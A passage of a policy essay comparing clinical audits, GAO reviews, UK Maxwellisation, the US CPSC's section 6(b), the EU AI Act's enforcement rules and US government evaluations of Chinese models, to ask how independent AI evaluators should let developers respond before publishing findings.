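More comparisons produce more false alerts. If the evaluator reported ten topics for each of the 30 systems, with 200 items per topic, it would make 300 comparisons and should expect about seven alerts by chance. *Clinical Outcomes Publication*, a manual for the audits (Keenan, Mullan and Cleaver, 2016), advises printing the number of outliers expected by chance beside the results. A reader who sees eight alerts when seven are expected by chance will then know not to give them much weight.

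### Where the analogy fails

The calculation assumes that test items are independent of one another, as patients usually are, but test items are often related. An evaluator might write 40 scenarios and reword each one five times to reach 200 items. If a system responds in the same way to all five versions, the test contains only 40 independent results and the standard deviation rises to 4.7 points. About three of the 30 ordinary systems would then exceed the 16.4% limit by chance. Ordinary systems can also differ less than the formula predicts, if some items are hard for every system and the rest are easy for all of them. A system that really is worse may then stay within the limits.

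AI evaluations often have no expected rate to compare a result with. A hospital audit can use the death rate from earlier years, but a new test of how AI systems respond to requests for forged invoices has no earlier results. Using the average of the tested systems as the target only partly solves this, because if all 30 systems fail about 40% of the time, none will be an outlier, however dangerous they all are.

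When there are few systems, a bad one also raises the average used as its target. Suppose three systems fail 8%, 8% and 17% of the 200 items. The third system is an alert when compared with the average of all three, 11%, but an alarm when compared with the average of the other two, 8%. The Department of Health suggested leaving a hospital out when calculating its own target for this reason, though it noted that this makes little difference when there are many hospitals.

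Ordinary systems also won't all have the same true failure rate. If their true rates vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 2 points, about two of the 30 will cross the alert line. Hospital results, too, vary more than chance explains. The Department of Health attributes much of the extra variation to imperfect adjustment for patient mix and to uneven data, and one of its remedies is to widen the limits. AI systems that answer the same items have no equivalent of patient mix, so if the evaluator runs them all correctly, the extra variation mostly reflects real differences between products. Widening the limits would hide those differences from buyers.

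Finally, a hospital can compare an audit's figures with its own patient records. The developer of an AI system has no records of its own from an outside test, so it can check only what the evaluator shares.

### Results for individual surgeons

The 2011 procedure did not cover individual doctors, although English audits had published patient death rates for individual heart surgeons since 2005. In 2013 the NHS extended the practice to other specialties, and by 2016 the programme covered more than 5,000 doctors.

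A doctor has more to lose from a false alarm than a hospital does, and Keenan and colleagues set out safeguards for the person named. The audit would telephone the doctor and supply the data and analyses, and the head of the department would have 25 working days to reply jointly with the doctor. Any doctor flagged for poor results could publish a response alongside them. If a doctor raised serious doubts about the data, the audit would discuss with HQIP what to do before publication. Keenan and colleagues also told hospitals not to restrict a doctor's work during the checks unless something else made this necessary.

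Doctors could not refuse to be named. A lawyer advised HQIP in 2014 that publication without consent would "on balance" be lawful, but only if audits took reasonable steps to make the data accurate. Those steps included allowing time for checks and corrections, and documenting that they had done so.

Keenan and colleagues did not expect audits to publish alerts about individual doctors, because they doubted that an audit could convey to the public how much less reliable an alert is than an alarm. The National Neonatal Audit Programme now publishes both alerts and alarms, but for hospital units rather than individual doctors.

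Individual results also rest on few patients. ACPGBI (2016), the association of British and Irish bowel surgeons, reported that none of the 784 surgeons in the 2015 bowel cancer results was an outlier. The data covered just under 60,000 patients, or at most about 76 per surgeon on average, and 2.8% of patients died within 90 days of planned surgery. A surgeon with 76 patients would expect about two deaths and would need seven to cross an alarm line. Even a surgeon whose patients died at twice the expected rate would have only about a 13% chance of crossing it, so finding no outliers gives limited reassurance. The same problem arises when an AI evaluator splits 200 items into a dozen topics and judges a system on each.

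By July 2016 the National Bowel Cancer Audit had written confirmation that it could report further outcomes by team instead of by surgeon. Death rates would still be published by surgeon, but no new measures were expected at that level, according to ACPGBI's undated notice *Publication of future outcomes*. Surgeons can also see their results privately through the National Consultant Information Programme, whose portal covers up to 63 general surgical procedures, according to ACPGBI's *New general surgery dashboard and data refresh for National Consultant Information Programme*. BAUS, the urological surgeons' association, says that consultant-level measures developed for the portal will not be published outside it. Medical directors can see these measures, so poor results can still have consequences without a public accusation based on a handful of cases.

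### A factual review for medical AI

The AI Assurance Lab at UMass Chan Medical School in Massachusetts gives AI companies a much narrower check. It assesses AI tools that doctors use in continuing education, such as systems that answer clinical questions. The lab tests a tool on 25 written scenarios from adult primary care. According to the school's *Assessment Framework*, the lab settles the scoring criteria before anyone reviews the tool's responses. It did not choose the scenarios at random, so it warns readers not to treat its findings as estimates of the tool's general performance. Alert and alarm lines would therefore make little sense, and the lab reports strengths and patterns of failure instead.

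Before finishing its report, the lab offers the company what UMass Chan Medical School's *Reports, Remediation, and Reassessment* calls a "controlled factual review". The company may check what the draft says about the system, its version and configuration, how learners use it, and the test conditions. The company supplied many of these facts before testing began, as UMass Chan Medical School's *Preparing for an Assessment* explains. It may not change the scoring criteria, and the lab keeps control of the clinical ratings and conclusions.

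This factual review clearly covers a wrong version number but not a complaint that the criteria are too harsh. It is less clear whether it covers a scoring mistake, such as a reviewer marking a tool down for omitting a warning that its answer contained. This is a factual error, but it is part of a clinical rating, and the review gives the company no stated right to have it corrected.

The company might not be able to find the error anyway. According to UMass Chan Medical School's *Scenario Packages*, the lab restricts access to the scenarios, model answers and detailed scoring criteria because it reuses the same package for other companies. A hospital facing an alarm, by contrast, receives all the relevant data and analyses. The company therefore has to rely on the lab's own staff to catch such mistakes. Under UMass Chan's *Assessment Process*, a senior clinician carries out an independent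 second review and helps settle important disagreements.

A company that accepts the criticism can fix its tool and pay for more testing, and the lab decides whether a limited retest is enough. The lab says the applicant receives the report, but does not promise to publish it. A company could therefore have every factual error in an unfavourable report corrected and still withhold the report from its customers, whereas an English hospital cannot withhold a confirmed alarm.

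## How public auditors clear a draft with the body they audit

Disputes over a clinical audit are mostly about figures, and corrected data can settle them. State auditors also publish judgements, for example that a ministry managed a programme badly, and corrected data cannot show whether such a judgement is fair. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lets the agency read the draft and object to it, but GAO decides the conclusions. Evaluators of AI systems make similar judgements when they call a safeguard weak or a test fair.

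### From exit conference to published report

GAO tries to settle the facts before the audited agency sees a draft. *Agency Protocols* (GAO, 2019) describes an *exit conference*, where staff who have finished collecting and analysing evidence meet the agency's officials to confirm that the facts behind the findings are current, correct and complete. They sometimes do this by going through a written statement of the facts. GAO's staff may discuss preliminary conclusions, but they don't give them to the agency in writing.

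GAO then sends the agency the draft, usually as a locked file, and allows between seven and 30 calendar days for comments. It sets the deadline based on how soon Congress needs the report and how much the two sides have already discussed. The U.S. Code's *Availability of draft reports* guarantees the full 30 days only to a few financial regulators, such as the Federal Reserve Board. Any other agency gets more than 30 days only if it shows the head of GAO that the extra time is necessary and likely to make the report more accurate. If the agency misses the deadline, the law forbids GAO to delay the report, so GAO publishes it without the comments and explains why they are missing.

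GAO expects the agency to take a single position on the main findings and to give reasons wherever it disagrees. If the agency offers further explanation, it must include any supporting documents so that GAO can verify them. GAO revises the draft where it thinks the agency is right. Otherwise, it describes the disagreement in the report and states its own position. It usually reprints the agency's letter in an appendix, but not the technical comments.

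Larkspur's evaluator could have followed the same steps. The developer would have pointed out the wrong version number in a technical comment, and the evaluator would have corrected the number without printing the comment. The complaint about forged invoices would have gone into the developer's letter, and the evaluator would have answered it in the report. If the developer had also spotted the misgraded answers at this stage, the evaluator would have lowered the failure rate before publication and, like GAO, would have had to report the change. The U.S. Code requires GAO to report every significant change it makes to a finding, conclusion or recommendation because of an agency's comments, and to explain why.

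This requirement makes it harder for an agency to get a finding softened in private, but GAO itself judges which changes are significant, and it might not count a dozen changes to milder adjectives. As a second safeguard, a congressional committee that asked for the audit can get the draft once GAO has sent it to the agency, and compare it with the final report.

GAO doesn't seek comments if early disclosure could compromise the results or put individuals at risk, or if a report largely repeats earlier work. When it investigates possible wrongdoing, it doesn't tell the agency that the work has begun. If it fears a leak, it can have officials read the draft in front of GAO staff, taking notes but returning every copy. An AI evaluator could use the same arrangement to show a developer transcripts that contain held-out test items.

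### What an agency can still keep from the public

An agency can't change GAO's conclusions, but it can sometimes prevent the public from reading them. If a draft contains classified or sensitive information, GAO asks the agency to mark the passages that need protection and doesn't determine the classification itself. When several agencies disagree about a passage, GAO applies the level chosen by the agency the information came from. GAO doesn't post reports with classified or sensitive content on its website.

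GAO also writes *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book, which auditors of federal, state and local programmes in the United States follow. The reporting rules in GAO's *Chapter 9* cover the views of responsible officials and confidential information. According to a slide summary from Deschutes County, Oregon, *GAGAS Chapter 9*, auditors seek officials' views on the findings, conclusions, recommendations and planned actions, and explain any disagreement. When auditors leave confidential information out of a report, they disclose the omission and consider whether it could distort the results or conceal improper actions. They can also issue two versions of the report.

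An AI evaluator could adopt the Yellow Book's rules on omissions almost unchanged. Copying GAO's deference on classification, by letting the developer decide what counts as a trade secret, would be riskier. When a federal agency marks a passage as classified, GAO can still send the full report to people outside the agency who have the right clearance. If a developer removes a passage from an evaluator's report, there may be no outsider entitled to read the original. The evaluator could reduce this risk by deciding for itself what counts as a trade secret, or by giving the full version to a regulator.

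### How a chance to reply took 14 months

British public inquiries also warn people they intend to criticise and let them respond before publication, a process that can take far longer. This is called *Maxwellisation*, after the businessman Robert Maxwell, who went to court in the 1970s over criticism of him in a government report. He lost, and according to Allen & Overy's *Maxwellisation critiquing the critics*, a law firm's commentary, one of the judges even denied that the inspectors had to show Maxwell their tentative conclusions. Inquiries nevertheless adopted the practice, largely because they feared similar lawsuits.

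*The Inquiry Rules 2006* (2006) made warning letters compulsory for inquiries that a minister sets up under the Inquiries Act 2005. Under rule 13(3), as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Protocol on Warning Letters* (2025) restates it, the chair may not include any explicit or significant criticism of a person in a report without first sending them a warning letter and giving them a reasonable opportunity to respond. The rule sets no number of days for this, but rule 15 sets out in detail what the letter must contain. In a Commons debate of November 2016, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Maxwellisation Process Debate* (2016), a minister said that nothing in the Act or the rules obliges a chair to change a report in response to the recipient's comments.

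The best-known delay happened outside these rules. Two financial regulators reviewed the 2008 failure of HBOS, a large British bank, and published their report in December 2015. Maxwellisation accounted for some 14 months of the wait, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee Commissions Maxwellisation Review* (2016). Parliament's Treasury Committee thought this excessive and asked a team of barristers led by Andrew Green to review the practice.

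Green explained what had happened in the HBOS review in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018). The regulators received about 1,425 representations in the first round. They then strengthened some criticisms and added criticisms of people who had not been involved before, so fairness required a second round. They had also shown people extracts from the draft without the documents behind it. When people asked for those documents, the regulators made them justify each request, and eventually disclosed 71. Green thought the trouble had probably started much earlier, when the regulators gathered evidence without showing witnesses enough of the case against them. He said his team had not audited the HBOS review, so this is an informed guess. An association of financial lawyers agreed with him, but many of its members had represented people in the review and had reason to blame the regulators.

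Of the ten financial reports that Green's team examined, only the HBOS report was disproportionately delayed. The team charted the deadlines for six of the reports, which ranged from one to three weeks. It concluded that people would rarely need more than 21 days. Ashurst, a law firm, worried that a strict timetable could be unfair. Ten of the 12 report authors who had used the process and gave evidence found it generally helpful, for example for correcting factual errors.

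The team saw little evidence that people had used the process to dilute criticism. But much of the team's evidence came from people who had written reports, and they would seldom volunteer that lawyers had talked them out of a finding. Green had also run the process for a report of his own and said he found it "extremely reassuring".

Statutory inquiries have had delays too. Robert Francis, who led the inquiry into failures of care at Mid Staffordshire hospitals, estimated that the compulsory letters had added at least six months. Brian Leveson said that following rule 13 exactly would have made it impossible for his inquiry into the press to report in time, according to *When Things Go Wrong*, a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE. These are the chairs' estimates, and nobody can know how long the inquiries would have taken under other rules.

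### Why the timing of the first objection matters

Inquiry chairs disagree about whether the letters are worth the trouble, and the legal scholar Emma Ireton explained why in a January 2025 policy brief. Some inquiries interview witnesses themselves and put the adverse evidence to them as they go. Most people have then answered the criticism before there is a draft, so sending everyone a letter repeats the work. Other inquiries ask witnesses to write their own statements. These witnesses tend to leave out whatever doesn't help them and may not learn what the inquiry holds against them until the letter arrives, so their replies can be some of the best information the inquiry gets.

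Green's team reached a compatible conclusion, that the law requires a fair chance to answer criticism before publication, but not a second chance for anyone who had one while the inquiry was collecting evidence. The team therefore advised chairs not to promise everyone a letter at the outset, but to decide who needs one once they have a draft. One MP complained to Green that any criticism now seemed to trigger the full process, even in reports by the National Audit Office, Britain's state auditor. Green replied that the duty of fairness applies to all public reports, but the extra step should be only for people who have not yet been able to respond.

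Several other countries do not require warning letters. In New Zealand, for example, an inquiry must make sure that a person knows the basis of an adverse finding and has had a chance to respond at some point during the inquiry, but it can choose how. A House of Lords committee recommended in 2014 that Britain revoke rules 13 to 15, and Green's team agreed. In 2024 another Lords committee preferred to keep the rules and add guidance, which Ireton considers a mistake. JUSTICE would remove only the duty to warn and keep the power to do so. The Lampard Inquiry's *Protocol on Rule 13 Warning Letters and the Opportunity to Respond Process* gives people a chance to answer criticism or factual errors in other people's evidence, in addition to the compulsory letters.

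If an AI evaluator sent a developer the first failed transcripts in the middle of a test, the developer could patch the system before the test was over. GAO's exit conference comes at a better point, after the auditors have finished their analysis but before they ask for comments on a draft. An evaluator that held a similar meeting about the failed transcripts could then set a short deadline for comments on the draft, because the developer would find little new in it. HBOS shows the problems with leaving that discussion until the draft stage.

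### Copying the auditor without the auditor's powers

A deadline protects GAO because GAO publishes even if the agency doesn't respond. But when an evaluator needs the developer's approval, as METR did for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, the developer can block the report by not responding. To prevent this, the contract would have to let the evaluator publish after the deadline, with or without a response. An evaluator that tests a public product doesn't need this clause, because it can announce a publication date and keep to it.

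Even with that clause, the evaluator has more to fear than GAO. GAO can enforce its right to an agency's records in court, and its money comes from Congress, not from the agencies it audits. An evaluator may struggle to enforce a strict deadline against a company whose next model it hopes to test.

Written comments are useful because they commit the company to a position that readers can examine. GAO also accepts oral comments, but it writes a summary and has the official check it. An evaluator could do the same after a telephone call from a developer's lawyers. However, an evaluator may receive more objections than it can handle. If it received 1,425, as the HBOS regulators did, and spent half an hour on each, one full-time employee would need about 18 weeks. A state auditor can usually find the staff for this, but a small nonprofit may give in on points where it was right. The HBOS regulators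 supplied a template for responses, which people failed to use properly. Green suggested that future inquiries could announce in advance that they won't consider responses in any other form. GAO also requires a single position from each agency, and the same rule would help here by preventing a company's engineers, lawyers and press office from sending inconsistent objections.

An evaluator needs no legal power and little money to answer a developer's objections publicly. It could print the developer's letter, its own reply and a list of the significant changes it made after the review. It could also deposit the original draft with a university or a regulator so that someone could verify the list, much as a congressional committee can obtain GAO's draft. These steps would not reveal what the evaluator left out before showing the developer a draft. Concern about future access can affect even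 a first draft, as it did for METR and Redwood Research.

The hardest feature for AI evaluators to copy is that the audited body has no veto. GAO can insist on its own conclusions without losing access, because a federal agency can't refuse to be audited. Some AI developers, however, will refuse access to an evaluator if they can't control the result. An evaluator that insists on its own conclusions may therefore have to test the public product, with much less evidence.

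## Legal rights to be heard before an authority publishes

A company can't refuse an authority that has a legal right of access. In return, the company has the protection of *due process*, the principle that a public authority must follow a fair procedure before it does someone serious harm.

Due process for a published finding has five parts. The authority notifies the company of what it intends to publish, shows it the evidence and gives it enough time to answer. It then gives reasons for its decision, including why it rejected the company's objections. An independent body, usually a court, can review that decision. Larkspur's developer got notice, some of the evidence and two weeks to answer, but it had nobody to appeal to when the evaluator rejected its complaint about forged invoices.

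### Why a company might fear publicity more than a fine

The EU's AI Act regulates *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer of such a model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €2 billion could pay at most €60 million. A damaging report that drove away 3% of its business would reduce its annual revenue by the same amount, although the developer would also save the cost of serving those customers. For a developer with a turnover of €50 million, the fine could reach €15 million, and a report would have to drive away 30% of its business to reduce its annual revenue by as much.

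A fine is also easier to reverse than the harm from publication, because the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine but can't bring back customers who left.

The US Constitution gives little protection against bad publicity alone. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let officials post notices in liquor shops forbidding sales to a named person, without hearing that person first. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the Court rejected the claim of a man whose photograph the police had circulated to shopkeepers on a flyer of "active shoplifters", though no court had convicted him. The Court said the cases differed because the liquor notice took away a legal right, the right to buy alcohol, while the flyer damaged only the man's reputation. A company that wants a hearing before a US agency publishes something about it therefore usually needs a statute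 that grants one.

Authorities have duties of this kind because of their powers. A regulator can compel a company to hand over evidence and may also decide the punishment. Its findings carry official weight even when they are wrong. A university group that tests a public chatbot has none of these powers and has its own right to speak, so the law mostly does not intervene until after publication, when a company can sue for defamation.

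### Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act

The fullest statutory model is section 6(b) of the US Consumer Product Safety Act (U.S. Code, *Public disclosure of information*), which restricts what the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can publish about household products. The section applies whenever the public could readily work out who made the product, even if the CPSC leaves out the brand name.

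At least 15 days before publication, the CPSC must, where practicable, send the manufacturer a summary of the information and give it a reasonable opportunity to comment. The CPSC must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that publishing it is fair in the circumstances and serves the purposes of the Act. Fairness is a separate test because accurate information can mislead. For example, the CPSC might correctly count 40 fires from one brand of heater and four from another. If the first brand sold ten times as many heaters, the two have the same fire rate, and publishing only the counts would be unfair to the first manufacturer.

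According to the law firm Mintz (2020), the CPSC judges a manufacturer's comments by how specific, complete and credible they are. If the manufacturer asks, the CPSC has to publish the comments, or a summary of them, with the information. The manufacturer therefore has a legal right of reply. Its right to evidence is weaker, because the CPSC may give it only a summary of the information, which might not contain what it needs to find a mistake. A summary of Larkspur's results would have given the failure rate and perhaps a few examples, and the developer would have missed the five misgraded answers.

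If the CPSC decides to publish a document that the manufacturer has called inaccurate, it must give the manufacturer at least five more days' notice, which allows time to go to court. A judge can block publication if the CPSC failed to take the reasonable steps the Act requires. The judge therefore considers how carefully the CPSC checked its information, not whether the heater is dangerous.

A manufacturer that uses the full 15 days to comment can thus delay publication by about 20 days without suing. If it then sues, the CPSC can ask for a fast hearing, which the court must decide within 30 days, bringing the total to about 50. In a 2008 law, Congress cut the first notice from 30 days to 15, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Information Disclosure Under Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act* explains, and the second from ten days to five.

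Claims of secrecy get stronger protection than claims of error. If the CPSC rejects a manufacturer's claim that a document contains trade secrets, the manufacturer can ask a court for a stay, and the document remains secret until the court rules on that request. Publication is not automatically paused if the manufacturer claims only that the document is inaccurate. A manufacturer that mainly wants delay may therefore have more reason to claim trade secrets.

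Section 6(b) lets the CPSC shorten both notice periods if it publishes a finding that public health and safety require it. The CPSC can skip the whole procedure when it has gone to court over an imminently hazardous product, or when it has reasonable cause to believe that a product breaks a safety rule. In all these cases, it must still correct mistakes afterwards.

Under that duty, the CPSC must take reasonable steps to publish a retraction if it finds it has released inaccurate or misleading information that reflects badly on a product's safety or a company's practices. It must do so "in a manner equivalent to that in which such disclosure was made". A changed line on a web page would hardly be enough after a national press release. By the same standard, an authority that had announced Larkspur's 17% to the newspapers would have had to send them the 12% as well.

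The retraction duty has two weaknesses. It depends on the CPSC itself finding the error, and it protects only companies. If the CPSC wrongly told parents that a cot was safe, section 6(b) would not require a retraction, although that mistake could do more harm than a false accusation. A separate rule helps readers a little. It requires the CPSC to have procedures to keep any safety information it releases on its own initiative accurate and not misleading, even if no manufacturer is identifiable. The same rule would cover coded and pooled results.

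### Delay, and a database without the same checks

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argues in *Delay and Secrecy* (2019) that big companies use section 6(b) to hold back safety information rather than to correct inaccuracies. The longest delays have come from lawsuits. In 1974 two consumer groups, one of them part of Public Citizen, asked the CPSC for its accident reports on televisions. Manufacturers sued to stop the release, and in 1980 the Supreme Court ruled for them in *CPSC v. GTE Sylvania*, holding that section 6(b) applied even to requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

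Mintz says, however, that manufacturers very rarely sue to block disclosure. This could mean that most notices are uncontroversial, or that manufacturers get what they want earlier because the CPSC softens its wording or waits. Telling these apart would require counting how often manufacturers' comments led to a real correction and how many days each correction delayed publication. A 20-day delay would be easy to defend if one comment in three exposed a serious error, but Public Citizen would have the better argument if only one in 100 did.

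The restrictions are tightest on information that companies must report about their own dangerous products. The CPSC generally can't publish it unless the company agrees, or the CPSC has filed a formal complaint or accepted a settlement. It can also publish after finding that public health and safety require disclosure with less than the usual notice. The aim is presumably to keep companies reporting, since a company would hesitate to submit evidence that might be published two weeks later. But this often lets the company with the most to hide decide whether the public reads its report. A law that required AI developers to report dangerous failures would face the same problem.

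In 2008 Congress also told the CPSC to create a searchable public database of reports about unsafe products. Consumers, doctors and others can submit reports, and the company concerned can add a comment. Section 6(b) does not apply to these reports, and the CPSC does not guarantee their accuracy. A parent can therefore read a complaint about a named cot even if the CPSC has not investigated it, but the CPSC must follow the full 6(b) procedure before publishing its own finding about the same cot.

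This division makes some sense because readers can discount an anonymous complaint more easily than an official finding. An AI regulator could do the same by posting users' reports of failures quickly, with a warning that nobody has checked them, and giving developers a longer hearing on its own conclusions. However, a competitor could submit false reports, or newspapers could ignore the warning.

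### What the AI Act gives developers

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer is complying with the EU AI Act, if the information it has already collected is not enough. It can also evaluate a model to investigate *systemic risks*, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. These powers took effect in August 2026 for new models. For models on the market before August 2025, they start in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026).

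The developer's general right to a hearing comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which sets rules for checking products already on sale. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, a law firm's copy of the AI Act provision, shows that the Act uses that regulation's procedure. Before an authority takes a measure, decision or order against a company, it must give the company at least ten working days to be heard. It must also state the exact grounds and tell the company how to challenge them. In an urgent case, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review what it did.

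These rights are clear when the Commission fines a developer or orders a model off the market, but less clear when it just calls a model dangerous in a published report. The developer would have to argue that the report is a "measure", and the Commission could answer that it had only described a test. A careful authority would offer the ten days anyway, because doing so would take little time and remove a ground for a lawsuit.

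Article 78 of the AI Act protects confidential information. The European Commission's *Recital 167* lists trade secrets, intellectual property and national security among the interests that authorities should protect. In practice, different readers get different amounts of detail. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a system in which sensitive information goes to smaller audiences, who must keep it confidential. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies can obstruct transparency by claiming that basic features of a system are secret. Competitors can seldom learn how to build a model from its failure rate, so a claim that the rate is a trade secret deserves more suspicion than the same claim about source code.

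### From the March draft to the July regulation

The AI Act left the details of evaluations and fines to a further regulation. The European Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. It adopted the final text, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on 20 July. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

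Industry groups thought the draft gave developers too few rights. The software trade association BSA (2026) asked for strong safeguards on confidentiality and due process. CCIA Europe, an association of computer, communications and internet companies, made the most detailed objections in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). The table compares its main requests with the result.

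| Issue | Draft, March 2026 | What CCIA Europe asked for | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to answer preliminary findings | 14 days | Four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases | 21 days |
| Length of the answer | 50 pages | A power to waive the limit | 50 pages, no waiver |
| Time to object before the Commission discloses material claimed as confidential | One week | Extensions for large or complex files | One week |
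| Objecting to an outside expert | No formal right | A right to object | Written observations |
| Urgent measures before proceedings open | Allowed | Remove the power, or hear the developer first | Allowed, no hearing added |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | Only on significant new evidence | "At any time" removed, but the list of grounds is open-ended |

CCIA Europe got part of what it wanted. Its complaint about length was weak, because the regulation allows 4,700 characters per page, so 50 pages can hold roughly 40,000 words of English, and annexes of evidence don't count towards the limit. The deadline matters more, because a developer that disputes a safety test may want to run it again, and 21 days might not be enough. But 21 days is the minimum, and the Commission can extend a deadline if the developer gives good reasons before it expires.

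The new right to comment on experts is also narrow. A developer can now tell the Commission that an expert lacks the required independence or expertise, for example because of past work for a rival. But the Commission can dismiss the expert on that basis only if the developer's observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove the point, so a developer with strong suspicions but incomplete proof will probably fail. This strict standard does prevent developers from stalling an evaluation by objecting to one expert after another.

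The most serious dispute was over urgent measures. The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it makes a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. CCIA Europe argued that the AI Act gives the Commission no such power over general-purpose models, and that the draft did not let developers be heard. The final regulation still does not provide for a hearing on these measures. Article 94 probably requires one, because an order to withhold a model is clearly a decision, and the rule it imports requires a hearing afterwards if there is no time beforehand. CCIA Europe wanted the hearing written into the regulation, which would have avoided a dispute about it during an emergency.

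The rules give developers more access to evidence than most evaluators do. Once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, the developer can request the documents they mention, with confidential parts removed. Lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside the company can usually see the whole file without redactions if they agree not to pass it on. This access avoids the late requests for documents that slowed the HBOS review. In exceptional cases, the Commission can still withhold a document if disclosing it would harm the party that supplied it more than it would help the developer's defence.

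Others objected that the draft did too little for the public. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) pointed out in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that the draft had no rule on publishing the outcome of an evaluation. He asked the Commission to publish a summary after each evaluation, with legitimate trade secrets removed, and to let researchers and civil society groups submit evidence during proceedings. The final regulation includes neither measure.

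Under the AI Act, the Commission can set a deadline for companies to mark the secrets in one of its decisions, which it would need to do before publishing the decision. But an evaluation that ends without a decision may never become public. A developer's customers have no clear right to read the Commission's findings, although the developer has a detailed right to answer them. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, goes further and requires the Commission to publish its main enforcement decisions, including the names of the parties and any penalties.

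### The US government's evaluations of Chinese models

The US government already publishes named results without a procedure like the Commission's. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published several evaluations of Chinese models. The first major one, published on 30 September 2025, followed from President Trump's AI Action Plan, which called for evaluations of foreign AI systems. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

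The public statements went beyond what the tests measured. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) noted that the report described Chinese models as "adversary AI". Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) reported that the US Commerce Secretary, whose department includes NIST, called reliance on such models "dangerous and shortsighted". Another laboratory can check a benchmark score by repeating the test, but no experiment can show whether "adversary AI" is a fair description. The company needs to answer these two kinds of claim differently, but readers saw them together.

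Later evaluations were more favorable to the Chinese developers. In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that it was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed, but about eight months behind the leading American ones. The eight-month estimate is based on CAISI's combined measure of capability, and a different mix of tests could change it.

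DeepSeek and Moonshot had released their models for download, so CAISI could test them without an agreement. It is unclear whether CAISI notified either developer of these findings or offered a chance to reply. Section 6(b) did not require it to, because that section binds only the CPSC. By contrast, NIST promises entrants in its face-recognition tests that it will rerun a faulty test.

A right to comment could have improved CAISI's 2025 report, which compared three DeepSeek models with American ones. DeepSeek could fairly have complained that the report compared R1, released in January 2025, with GPT-5, which came out seven months later. CAISI could have answered that another of the three, V3.1, came out in the same month as GPT-5. Both points would have informed readers, and neither would have required CAISI to change a score.

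A developer that finds a mistake after publication can use the Information Quality Act, a US law from 2000 that requires federal agencies to have a procedure for affected people to request corrections to information an agency has published. DeepSeek could send NIST a request identifying the faulty figure and explaining the error, and ask for reconsideration if NIST refused. However, the budget office's guidelines for the Act exclude press releases, so DeepSeek could challenge a wrong benchmark score in the report but probably not the Commerce Secretary's remark in a press release.

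The courts offer little more. Salt producers disputed government statements about salt and blood pressure, but in *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006) a federal appeals court held that the Information Quality Act gives nobody a legal right to accurate information. A developer could also challenge a report as an unlawful agency action, but courts have been reluctant to treat reports as agency actions. In 2002 the same appeals court refused to review a government report on the dangers of second-hand smoke because the report had no direct legal consequences for the tobacco companies. Federal law also bars libel suits against the US government. A developer that thinks CAISI has misjudged its model must therefore either persuade NIST to correct NIST's own work or publish its own rebuttal, which people may not read.

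### Audits that state laws require

US state legislators have mostly chosen to put private auditors between the government and the developer. Illinois does this in SB 315, which requires yearly audits starting in 2028. Because the developer hires the auditor, their contract can specify when the developer sees a draft and how it can object. The developer doesn't need a legal right to be heard by an auditor it can replace the next year, though it would need one if a state official used the audit to accuse it publicly. A right to be heard also doesn't address the greater risk for readers of the audit, which is that the auditor will be too lenient.

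The 2025 text of California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to assess and certify AI models. Each year, those bodies would have reported their aggregate results to the attorney general and the legislature. The reports would have contained no findings against any one developer, so nobody would have needed a hearing. But a hospital choosing between two certified models would not have learned from the reports which had only just passed.

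## Contracts between AI developers and invited evaluators

When a developer invites an evaluator to examine its internal systems, the two negotiate what will be made public. Neither can rely on a statute like section 6(b), so the contract alone determines what the evaluator may publish and what opportunity the developer has to object.

These contracts usually start with confidentiality terms. Reuters saw one that could bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies ask the same of most firms they work with, and a firm that installs their office software loses nothing by agreeing. But an evaluator's job is to report what it learns, and almost everything it learns inside the company is confidential. A consent clause can therefore give the developer, in effect, a right to approve the whole report, even if the contract never mentions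 approval.

How much the developer can redact depends on the contract's wording. For example, an evaluator might learn that a developer's monitoring system checks only a tenth of what its AI agents do. If the contract lets the developer redact any non-public information, the developer can remove that figure without giving another reason. If it allows redaction only of details that would help an attacker or a competitor, the developer has to explain how the figure would help them.

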